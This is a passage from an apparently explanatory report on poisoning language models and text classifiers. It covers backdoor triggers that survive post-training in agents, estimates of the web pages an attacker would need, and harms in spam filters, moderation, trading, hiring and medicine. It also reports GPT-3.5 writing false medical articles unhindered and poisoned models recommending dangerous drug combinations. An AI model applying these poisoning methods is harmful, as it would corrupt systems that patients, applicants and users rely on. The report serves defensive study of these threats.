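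*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a tougher test, in which the poison had to survive three stages of clean post-training and then make an AI agent run a harmful command. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again poisoning 0.1% of them. With an ordinary file path containing a company's name as the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, and the average rate for a single attempt was 50.9%. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were only 10.5% and 1.8%.

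The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference, so this does not prove that ordinary triggers last longer than rare ones. The prompts containing a file path asked for help setting up software, where a command of this kind could seem appropriate, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks. Models trained without poison never produced the command on either set of prompts, so the poison was necessary to produce it.

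Poisoning with 250 documents had no effect after post-training at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts. These were single runs, and the results were erratic. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rates after the last stage of post-training were 0.6% for the small model, 20.8% for the medium model and 0.8% for the large model.

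The paper cites Souly and colleagues as having shown that pretraining poison survives post-training, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their 250 documents produced gibberish immediately after pretraining, which doesn't establish how many documents a lasting backdoor of any kind would need.

### Why a shifted preference may fade

An attacker may want to change a model's answers generally, without using a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this by training models on short texts that favoured one company over its rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped.

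In the model with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised this preference from 52.5% to 71.5%, an increase of 19.0 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, the increase was only 2.6 points. The table shows the increase over an unpoisoned model at four model sizes, first for poison written as a dialogue with speakers marked "User" and "Assistant", and then for the same kind of text without those markers.

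| Model weights | Dialogue, before fine-tuning | Dialogue, after fine-tuning | No markers, before fine-tuning | No markers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Without markers, the effect vanished after fine-tuning in the two largest models but not in the smaller ones. Graf and colleagues used only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

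A preference could plausibly fade faster than a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains a rare trigger, such as the strings Kurita and colleagues used, so the backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. A preference between two companies, however, affects how the model answers ordinary questions, and fine-tuning data consists largely of such questions and their answers. Training a model to give balanced comparisons could reduce the preference even if neither company appeared in the examples.

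Other results fit this explanation less well. Zhang and colleagues found that shifted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poison that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact was much more durable than poison that demonstrated it in sample dialogues. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.7% for the stated fact and 3.2% for the dialogues. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but don't correct a belief.

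Variety in the poisoned text may partly explain whether its effect lasts. Graf and colleagues used 40 handwritten texts for each pair of companies. At about 50 tokens each, filling 0.1% of the largest model's 52 billion training tokens would require repeating every text roughly 26,000 times. The poisoned text in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* covered thousands of topics in dozens of styles. A model trained on the same idea in many contexts may retain it better than one that has memorised a few sentences, but neither experiment isolated the effect of variety.

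### Do larger models and longer training help the attacker?

These studies also found different effects of model size. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models lost more of the preference during fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, larger models kept more of the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 92.7% at 4 billion. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for the attack that extracted private text. The models in all three studies were far smaller than today's leading ones, so these trends may not hold for them.

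Training length is another gap, because developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, which gives clean text more opportunity to weaken a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on only about 5% of the dataset they drew on. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) offers a more realistic testbed, with French and English models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The team deliberately included three kinds of harmless poison, among them invented facts and language-switching triggers. They released the models with hundreds of intermediate versions, so other researchers can study how the effects change during long training.

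### How many web pages would an attacker need?

Graf and colleagues combined their inclusion probability for comments, 0.13%, with Souly and colleagues' result. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the data would have to attempt:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

This treats one comment as equivalent to one of Souly and colleagues' documents. But those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, the attacker needs far more comments:

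250 × 1,680 / 50 = 8,400 comments

8,400 / 0.0013 ≈ 6.5 million pages

An attacker who targeted only pages that allow comments would post far fewer comments than this, since about 4% of those comments would reach the data.

| If success depends on | Comments needed in the training data | Crawled pages attempted | Comments actually posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
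| Number of tokens | 8,400 | 6.5 million | 210,000 |

Researchers have not settled whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the total number of poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues did not vary document length separately from the number of documents, so their main experiment is consistent with both. They suggest that a model needs many separate weight updates, which favours the number of documents. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack took between 100,000 and a million tokens. That range includes the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but the agreement could be a coincidence.

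*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that neither the number of poisoned documents nor the amount of poisoned text is enough to predict success. Its poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used, and slightly more text, but the poisoning had almost no effect after post-training. The behaviour was harder to learn than the one Souly and colleagues studied, and it had to survive more training.

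The estimates also assume that a gibberish comment survives filtering as often as the fluent ones that Graf and colleagues tested. If the developer trained only on rewritten pages, in which 1.2% of random strings survived, the lower estimate of 190,000 pages would rise to about 16 million.

Changing a preference would take an even larger campaign, judging by the lowest dose that Graf and colleagues tried. That dose was 0.001% of the training tokens, which for their largest model is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,400 comments. To get that many into the data, an attacker would have to try to post on about 8 million pages, and the preference rose by only 2.3 points after fine-tuning.

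## What could chosen errors do in security, moderation, finance and government?

Suppose a company receives 100,000 phishing messages a day and its filter stops 99% of them. One attacker sends 500 of those messages, and about five reach an inbox. The attacker then poisons the filter's training data to create a backdoor that works 90% of the time, and puts the trigger in all 500 messages. About 450 now arrive. Phishing from everyone else still gets through at the old rate of 1%, so the overall catch rate becomes:

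1 − (450 + 995) / 100,000 ≈ 98.6%

The attacker gets ninety times as many messages through, while the filter's overall performance falls by less than half a percentage point. If one recipient in 50 gives away a password, the attacker collects nine passwords a day instead of one every ten days. The company may not notice even the small fall in performance. The filter still stops 99% of the company's test messages because they don't contain the trigger, and the company learns about phishing that reaches inboxes mainly from user reports.

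A general loss of accuracy could also let in 450 extra messages, but they would be spread across all senders, and no sender could rely on getting through. With the poisoned filter, one sender knows in advance that a message will probably arrive, so it is worth spending hours on a convincing message to the finance director.

The harm a wrong label causes depends on what happens next and whether anyone can step in. The classifier experiments described so far measured wrong labels, not stolen money, lost jobs or missed warnings, so claims about those harms are inferences.

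### Email that disappears

A poisoned filter can also hide legitimate mail. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, a word-counting filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker could email the victim and that the filter would later train on those messages as spam. The attacker needed no false labels, because the messages really were spam.

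The broad attack was the availability attack described earlier, which put tens of thousands of ordinary words in each spam message. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users. However, about 200 of these messages contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so an operator who checked message length could have spotted them.

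Nelson and colleagues illustrated the focused attack with a hypothetical contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing rival bids. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rivals' names, products and employees. After its next update, the filter treats those words as signs of spam, and a rival's bid goes to the spam folder.

In one test of a targeted attack on a spam filter, researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed the filter's label for that email in 60% of cases. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Some targets were labeled "unsure" instead of "spam", which hides them only if the email program files unsure messages in a separate folder.

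The rival loses the contract, and the customer may pay more than necessary. A phone call before the deadline to confirm that the bid arrived would prevent both. The operator is unlikely to catch the attack earlier. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that rejects any training message that makes the filter noticeably worse on known mail. In a small test, it caught every message from the broad attack but could not tell the focused attack from ordinary spam, because the targeted email had not yet arrived.

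Attackers may find it harder to get unwanted mail through a filter than to block wanted mail. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which changing a small share of spam labels to "legitimate" made a filter much worse at detecting spam, but ordinary tests would reveal such a general decline. Kurita and colleagues' backdoor preserved normal performance but got spam through only 58% of the time. At that rate, about 290 of the 500 phishing messages in the opening example would arrive, still nearly 60 times as many as before.

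SpamBayes is a poor model of a large provider's filter today. Even in 2008, as Nelson and colleagues point out, SpamAssassin used its learned classifier as only one part of a broader filter. If a filter also checks the sender's identity and the links in a message, misclassifying the text may not be enough to get spam delivered. But filters such as Gmail's still keep learning from new messages, as SpamBayes does.

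### False reports about threats

Security teams also collect threat intelligence, which is text about attackers from sources such as advisories, blog posts and forum messages. Software can extract the names of malicious programs and the internet addresses they use, and turn them into rules for blocking traffic. If a false report leads the software to label an attacker's address as harmless, the firewall lets the attacker's traffic through. If the software labels a supplier's address as malicious, it could cut a hospital or a factory off from that supplier.

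In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write false threat reports. They added these to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that security software can consult. The software then gave wrong answers, and professional threat hunters were about as likely to believe the false reports as the real ones. NIST uses a narrow definition of poisoning, under which false database entries count only if a model also trains on them. Either way, the threat hunters' judgments suggest that an expert reviewer would not reliably stop such a report.

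Developers are still working on this kind of software. *GRID* (2026) describes a way to train language models to build knowledge graphs from security articles, and reports that no high-quality public dataset exists for this. The paper shows that researchers are interested, but doesn't show that such software is widely used. The shortage could help an attacker, since many teams would probably download the first convincing dataset published.

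Hershkovitz warns that poisoned threat feeds could hide attacks from military networks, but gives no measurements. Karlsen and Eilertsen give better evidence that a text model can fail to detect a chosen attacker. In their experiment, models dismissed every malicious alert from one user, although the researchers wrote the training data themselves. A security team could require two independent sources before it changes a blocking rule. That works only if the sources really are independent, and security blogs often repeat one another's reports.

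### Abuse left up and lawful speech taken down

Content moderation offers the clearest evidence that text models now make consequential decisions on a large scale. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company was testing tools built on large language models and planned to rely less on contractors. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, language models already handle about half of the moderation requests that people used to, and Meta plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content.

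The Decoder adds that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. Because those decisions act as labels, a group of dishonest reviewers could in principle poison the models. There is no sign that anyone has done this at Meta.

Several experiments have made classifiers overlook abuse. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) poisoned 3% of the training data for a toxic-comment detector, using triggers that human readers were unlikely to notice. The detector then let through at least 97% of toxic comments that contained the trigger. An attacker who cannot set labels succeeds much less often. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), correctly labelled poison had no effect on a hate-speech classifier at 0.5% of the training data and succeeded about 60% of the time at 10%.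 Accuracy on ordinary posts stayed near 90% throughout.

Results also vary between models for no obvious reason, so a platform can't tell from a model's size how exposed it is. In *ToxScreen*, backdoors that made a model label harmful prompts as safe worked almost every time in models with 1 and 4 billion weights, and usually worked in much larger ones. But in Llama 3.1 8B they worked only 2% to 15% of the time.

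If abuse stays up, the person it targets can report it. But if the platform sends the report to the same classifier, the classifier will probably pass the text again because it still contains the trigger. A report helps only if it reaches a person or a different model. Even then, the platform can remove a threat or a home address only after other people have read it.

Poisoning can also cause a platform to remove lawful posts. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports an attack on a regularly retrained safety classifier for chatbots. The poisoned classifier blocked 97% to 98% of harmless requests that mentioned a chosen AI product, but fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. It also blocked 30% to 56% of requests that mentioned rival products, so the error was less precise than intended. On a social network, a similar attack could target the name of a political party, a union or a protest.

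An attacker could also target the way a group of people writes. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, researchers fine-tuned small Llama models on data that paired African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped answers. When these examples made up 1% of the data, the smaller model's answers to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to standard English changed little. The experiment measured generated text and did not test moderation, but it shows that a small amount of poisoned data can teach a model to associate a dialect with a harmful response. A moderation model that learned such an association would affect people who had never heard of the attack.

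Average accuracy figures could hide this. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1% of lawful posts, and 0.5% of lawful posts are about one protest. If poisoning raises the wrongful removal rate for those posts to 50%, the overall rate rises only to:

0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 50% ≈ 1.2%

According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta has defended its new systems by saying that in its own tests they made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Even if those averages are right, they don't show how the systems treat any particular subject or group.

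People whose posts are removed can usually appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that people still make the final decision when a user appeals against the loss of an account, but employees say it has become much harder to reach anyone who can reverse a mistake. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) cites records from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, which logged 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. Only 98 of the 296 appeals in its records had a documented reply. These are one group's records of alleged errors, and nothing suggests that poisoning caused them. They do suggest that appeals would be a slow way to discover poisoning, and a post about a protest may not be restored until the protest is over.

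### Trading on a misread story

Investment firms can buy sentiment scores from data vendors such as RavenPack. These scores rate how good or bad a news story is for a company. A trading program can combine them with prices and other data and buy or sell without waiting for a person to read the story.

Suppose a program sells a company's shares when the average score of the day's stories falls below −0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Twenty stories about a product recall each score −0.4. If a backdoor changes the scores of six of them to +0.4, the average becomes:

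(14 × −0.4 + 6 × 0.4) / 20 = −0.16

The program doesn't sell. An attacker who expected this could sell first at a better price and leave the firm's clients with the loss. The firm could prevent this by comparing scores from two unrelated classifiers, or by having someone read the stories before a large trade.

Experiments by Kurita and colleagues, which used company names as triggers in a sentiment classifier, support the first step of this chain. They did not use financial news or connect the classifier to a trading program, so the loss to investors is an inference. Hershkovitz lists trading, credit scoring and fraud detection among the systems an attacker could distort for profit, but does not test this with an experiment.

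The difficulty of the attack would depend heavily on how the training data is labelled. If annotators decide whether old stories were good or bad news, a dishonest annotator can supply false labels. If the developer labels each story by what the share price did next, the attacker would have to move real prices or tamper with the records. A large company is also a difficult target because thousands of correctly labelled stories mention it.

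Markets can react quickly to a single piece of text. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the report. Many commentators blamed trading programs that respond to headlines, though human traders could also have reacted to the post.

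The report was false, but nobody had poisoned a model, and a program that classified it as bad news was working correctly. A poisoned classifier would give a true story the wrong score. This would probably do less damage to the market as a whole, since other firms would interpret the story correctly, but it could last much longer. Everybody could see that the White House was intact, whereas a firm may never compare an old score with the story behind it, because a few bad trades look like ordinary bad luck.

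### Job applicants, benefit claimants and legal documents

Employers use software to sort applications before a recruiter reads them. In May 2025, a US federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective lawsuit claiming that Workday's screening software had disadvantaged them. Workday denies the claim. The case is about alleged discrimination, not poisoning, but it shows how much may depend on these systems.

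Suppose software ranks 2,000 applications and a recruiter reads the top 100. If the software is trained on past decisions, a corrupt recruiter could mark applications that contain an unusual phrase as successful and sell the phrase to applicants. Each buyer would get onto the shortlist and push one honest applicant off it. A recruiter would then read the buyer's application and might reject it, but nobody would read the application that dropped to 101st place.

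To exclude somebody, the attacker would need a trigger that already appears in the victim's application, such as the name of a small college or a former employer. The victim would receive a standard rejection and have no reason to suspect an attack. An employer could look for such errors by having recruiters review a random sample of low-ranked applications. These scenarios extrapolate to job applications from results on reviews and toxic comments. If the software prompts a language model instead of using a trained classifier, an applicant would probably find prompt injection easier than poisoning.

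Public agencies face a similar problem, but the people they serve have fewer alternatives. Hershkovitz writes that governments increasingly use shared AI components for immigration, benefits and fraud detection, and describes hypothetical cases in which poisoned models misjudge a visa applicant's risk or deny support to eligible people. If a model labels a claim as suspicious and the agency automatically stops the payment, the claimant may miss a rent payment before anyone reviews the case. The agency could reduce this danger by having an official approve each refusal and give the claimant specific reasons, provided the official examines the claim rather than simply accepting the model's score.

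A fraudster would want the opposite error, a wrongful approval. Agencies are less likely to discover wrongful approvals because people who receive money they aren't owed rarely appeal.

In large lawsuits, lawyers often label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant and train a classifier to rank the rest. US courts have accepted this method since 2012. A dishonest reviewer who marked every sampled document about one project as irrelevant could teach the classifier to rank the rest of that project's documents low, and the opposing side might lose a case it should have won.

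Lawyers can check a random sample of the documents that the classifier discarded. This measures the average error well and a chosen error badly. If the classifier has hidden 200 important documents among 500,000 discarded ones, and the lawyers read 2,000 at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − 200 / 500,000)^2,000 ≈ 55%

If they find exactly one, the estimated share of missed documents is 0.05%, which both sides might consider excellent.

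### Intelligence that nobody reads

An intelligence agency collects far more text than its analysts can read. If a model ranks 10,000 items a day and analysts read the top 200, an attacker can keep them from seeing a report by moving it from 150th place to 300th, without getting it deleted or marked as irrelevant. A warning about a planned attack could then go unread until after the attack.

An attacker could also fill the top of the list with other material. The search-ranking model that Tong and colleagues poisoned nearly always ranked a document first if it contained the trigger. An attacker who could get 200 worthless items to the top in this way would push everything else out of the analysts' view. The analysts would notice a list full of nonsense, but they might not notice one full of plausible reports about the wrong region. Tong and colleagues tested ordinary search, and an agency's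 ranking system may work quite differently.

The US military already uses general language models. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, reports that the Pentagon is adopting commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil. The article promotes a conference and does not show that these models are used to select which reports analysts see. Its example of a poisoned military system involves images of vehicles, and many of Hershkovitz's examples also involve images or sensors. Poisoning could plausibly affect systems that sort text, but neither source reports a test of this.

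Hershkovitz is particularly concerned about backdoors that stay inactive until a crisis. The trigger might be a phrase that appears in reports only when an army mobilises, so peacetime tests would never include it. The argument about testing is sound, but the attacker might lose the backdoor before needing it, because it has to survive every round of retraining and disappears if the agency switches to an unrelated model.

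Analysts often have other sources, such as a colleague's call or a report from an allied service, and can search the collection directly by name or place. These habits protect against a poisoned ranking model only while analysts keep using them. Hershkovitz also points out that suspicion alone can be damaging. An adversary could spread a rumour that a model may be poisoned, and commanders who hear it might slow their decisions or abandon a tool that works.

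### Which harms last longest?

The ratings in the comparison below are judgements based on these chains of events, and any of them could change depending on how careful the operator is.

| Error | Reversibility | Scale | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing reaches the inbox | Passwords are easy to change; stolen money and data are hard to recover | Hundreds of messages a day from one attacker | Medium; some recipients report it |
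| A legitimate email goes to spam | High before a deadline, low afterwards | One message or a few | Medium; the sender may follow up |
| Abuse stays online | Low once people have read it | Every post with the trigger | Medium; victims report it, but the same model may judge the report |
| Lawful posts disappear | High for the post, low for its timing | Everyone who uses a phrase or dialect | Low for one person, higher for a group that compares experiences |
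| A trading program misreads news | Low for completed trades; compensation is possible | One firm, or all the clients of one data vendor | Low; it looks like a poor forecast |
| An employer rejects an applicant | Low once the job has gone | One person, or everyone with a common background | Very low |
| An agency stops a benefit | High for the payment, lower for debt or eviction | One person to thousands | Medium if claimants appeal |
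| Lawyers miss a document | Medium; a court may reopen the case | One case | Low |
| Analysts miss a warning | None after the event | A few reports, possibly many lives | Very low before the event |

Errors are hardest to notice when something fails to happen. A person who receives a phishing message can see it, but a rejected applicant or an analyst with an incomplete reading list doesn't know what is missing. Operators who rely on complaints to find faults will therefore find wrongful approvals and deliveries in some systems and wrongful refusals in others, but almost no wrongful omissions.

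### One base model, many buyers

All these harms could grow in scale if many organisations build their classifiers on the same base model. Hershkovitz describes a single poisoned language model that misjudges visa applications, emergency alerts and signs of fraud in several departments at once. None of the departments would have made a mistake with its own data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* partly supports this concern. The backdoor survived three later stages of training, and the poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. On one set of prompts without the trigger, they never produced the harmful command, and in a second test they did so in at most 0.06% of samples. A buyer who ran normal tests would have found nothing wrong. But the backdoor affected a command the model wrote, not a label, and it often failed even with the trigger.

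An attacker who poisons a base model also doesn't know what labels each buyer will use. Kurita and colleagues dealt with this by designing their backdoors for a known type of task, such as detecting toxic comments. Wan and colleagues' result is more worrying for organisations that share a model, because their trigger made a model give the favourable label on thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. These tasks all concerned sentiment or harmful language, so it is uncertain whether the trigger would also make a model label a visa form "low risk" or a phishing email "legitimate".

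Sharing a model also gives defenders more chances to find the problem. Suppose 200 organisations fine-tune the same poisoned model and the backdoor survives in 40 of them. If each of the 40 has a 1% chance of discovering it in a given year, and they look independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

An attacker who poisoned only one organisation's classifier would face a 1% chance of discovery. Having 40 organisations test software built on the same base model raises that chance less if they all run the same standard tests, because they will all miss the same trigger. One organisation's discovery helps the other 39 only if that organisation publishes what it found and the others know which base model their own software uses.

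## What could a poisoned model do in medicine?

Many hospitals are likely to use the same base models. Privacy rules discourage them from sending patient records to outside companies, and few can afford to train a language model from scratch. Many developers therefore adapt an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, as Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. The harm from a poisoned base model would depend on what each hospital used it for.

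### Medical jobs and their training text

Medicine already uses text models. Goh and colleagues say current applications include medical scribes, which write up consultations, and triage tools in emergency departments. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that MyChart, a website where patients write to their doctors, can draft the doctors' replies. Carew, a physician who summarises research for colleagues, recommends the question-answering tools OpenEvidence and DoximityGPT as supplements to older reference works, though he distrusts some of their answers. Drug companies search for new treatments using databases that software built from medical papers.

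It is less clear how widely hospitals rely on models for the jobs closest to classification, which are sorting patients' messages, assigning billing codes to records and extracting findings from notes. The training text differs from job to job, and so do the people who could alter it:

| Job | Usual training text | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting patients' messages | Past messages with urgency labels from staff | Staff, labelling contractors, intruders |
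| Coding records | Past notes with the codes that coders chose | Coders and the firms that employ them |
| Extracting findings from notes | Notes marked up by clinicians, plus the medical text behind the base model | Annotators; the base model's publisher |
| Answering questions | Web pages, medical papers, exam questions | Anyone who can publish a web page |
| Mining the literature | Abstracts of papers and preprints | Anyone who can get a paper or preprint online |

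Researchers also depend on a few public collections of patient records. The best known is MIMIC-III, which covers more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Outsiders cannot edit it, but a tampered copy could affect many later studies.

### False articles in The Pile

The best-known medical experiment concerns question answering. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, an open collection of text for training language models. They first asked which parts a stranger could contaminate if somebody rebuilt it today. They rated the medical papers and abstracts from PubMed as stable, as well as Wikipedia because of its moderators, although they acknowledged the snapshot attack described by Carlini and colleagues. They rated Common Crawl and several sites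 with user-written content as vulnerable. Most mentions of medical topics came from PubMed, but Common Crawl supplied a significant share.

TechSpot reports that the researchers chose 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They attacked half of the topics and kept the others as controls. For each attacked topic, GPT-3.5 wrote 5,000 articles that resembled research papers but contradicted accepted practice. The model's safeguards did not stop it, and 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

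Alber and colleagues then trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens. The false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. To test smaller proportions, they also trained models with 4 billion weights on about 105 billion tokens, using false articles about vaccines. They attacked only models that they had trained themselves, although an account by NYU Langone, their own institution, gives the impression that they poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

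These models simply continued the text they received. The researchers, who included practising doctors, gave them openings such as a disease name followed by "treatment" or "risks". They read hundreds of the continuations from clean and poisoned models and judged whether each could harm a patient.

At the higher doses, the poisoned models wrote more harmful text about both the attacked topics and medical topics that the researchers had not attacked. The attack was therefore less selective than the backdoors described earlier. The smallest dose with a statistically significant effect was 0.001% of training tokens, in a model with 4 billion weights. That is one million tokens, or about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to the paper as quoted by Tangermann.

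Carew gives the P value for this result as 0.038, so if the poison did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The result is good evidence that small doses deserve attention, but weak evidence that 0.001% is a threshold. It does not show that such a dose ruins a model, although some headlines suggested that it did.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. Writing them would cost less than $100, not counting the work of getting them into scraped data. The estimate assumes that the poison's effect depends on its share of the training data. If the number of documents mattered instead, as Souly and colleagues found for rare triggers, 2,000 articles might still be enough. But a great deal of accurate text about vaccines would counteract the false articles,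 so their share may predict the effect better here.

### Why medical exams did not reveal the damage

The poisoned models did as well as the clean one on five standard medical tests: MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA and two medical parts of a general test called MMLU. The questions in these tests have fixed answers, come mostly from exams, and are spread across all of medicine. The two MMLU parts have only 272 and 265 questions, so few could have been about the attacked topics.

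Another, simpler explanation may be that models this small usually score little better than guessing on medical exams, so they had few correct answers to lose. These tests missed the damage in these models, but a stronger model's scores might have dropped.

Goh and colleagues propose testing clinical reasoning instead, such as working through a difficult diagnosis or planning a patient's care. They expect a poisoned model's faults to be easier to detect in these tasks than in a single exam question. This is plausible for general misinformation of the kind Alber and colleagues studied, but not for a backdoor.

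Alber and colleagues also tried three common ways of improving a model's answers. They told the model poisoned at 0.001% to follow the best evidence and avoid harm, and separately gave it relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million. They fine-tuned another model, poisoned at 0.1%, on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these measures significantly reduced harmful text. However, the models had not learned to follow instructions or use supplied documents, and the researchers say other models might respond differently.

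### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The researchers had more success checking what the models wrote against a knowledge graph of medical facts. GPT-4 first breaks a passage into three-part statements, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". A second program finds the closest matching terms in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain the resulting statement, the method flags it as potentially harmful. A separate step handles negatives, because the program tended to match "does not treat" with "may treat".

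The graph held 416,302 statements about 21,706 concepts. With it, the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged really were harmful (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) ≈ 85.7%

These figures probably overstate how well the check would perform in a hospital, because most of the test passages were harmful. The paper's supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, and the results per 1,000 test passages can be calculated from the three figures. About 715 passages were harmful, and the check caught 657 of them. It wrongly flagged about 161 of the 285 harmless passages, or 56%.

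Suppose a hospital's system gives 1,000 answers, ten of them harmful. At the same rates, the check would catch nine of the ten but also flag about 560 of the 990 harmless ones. Staff would soon stop reading the warnings. A model that writes more clearly might cause fewer false alarms, but someone would have to measure this on realistic answers before relying on the check.

The check would also miss several kinds of error. A statement with three parts has little room for a dose or a time limit, so a correct drug at ten times the right dose could pass. An answer that leaves out a vital warning contains no false statement to flag. The graph holds general facts, so it cannot reveal that a drug is wrong for a particular patient. And if a classifier's only output is "routine", the check has no medical claim to look up.

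### A poisoned breast-cancer model

The other medical experiments used later stages of training. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Das, Tariq and colleagues started with BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical text. They fine-tuned it on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast-cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, and then again on poisoned questions and answers.

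The researchers made the poison by having GPT-3.5 answer questions about treatment and side effects and include a chosen word in its answers. In one example, the word was mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy, and the poisoned answer recommended it instead of Tylenol for pain. The poisoned model used the chosen words much more often than the clean model did, and automatic measures of writing quality hardly changed.

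Those measures only show that the sentences were fluent. Das and colleagues describe the poison as clean-label because it reads naturally, but an oncologist reading the training answers would see that mesna is not a painkiller. The test was also narrow, with 44 questions, which the researchers expanded with synonyms into 1,936 question-and-answer pairs. It counted how often a word appeared and did not measure how often the advice would have harmed someone.

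### Fine-tuning on wrong medical advice

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) poisoned larger commercial and open models. They used 1,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-III for training and 200 for testing. For each note, they prepared a normal and a harmful answer to each of three requests. The harmful answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that raises the risk of bleeding), or ordered a long list of unnecessary scans.

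The table compares models fine-tuned on the normal answers with models fine-tuned on the harmful ones. Each figure is the share of test patients for whom the model made the recommendation.

| Model | Vaccine, normal → harmful training | Dangerous drug pair, normal → harmful | MRI scan, normal → harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
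| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

The researchers found that the poisoned models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models also gave plausible reasons for bad advice, such as a chronic illness that supposedly made a vaccine unsafe.

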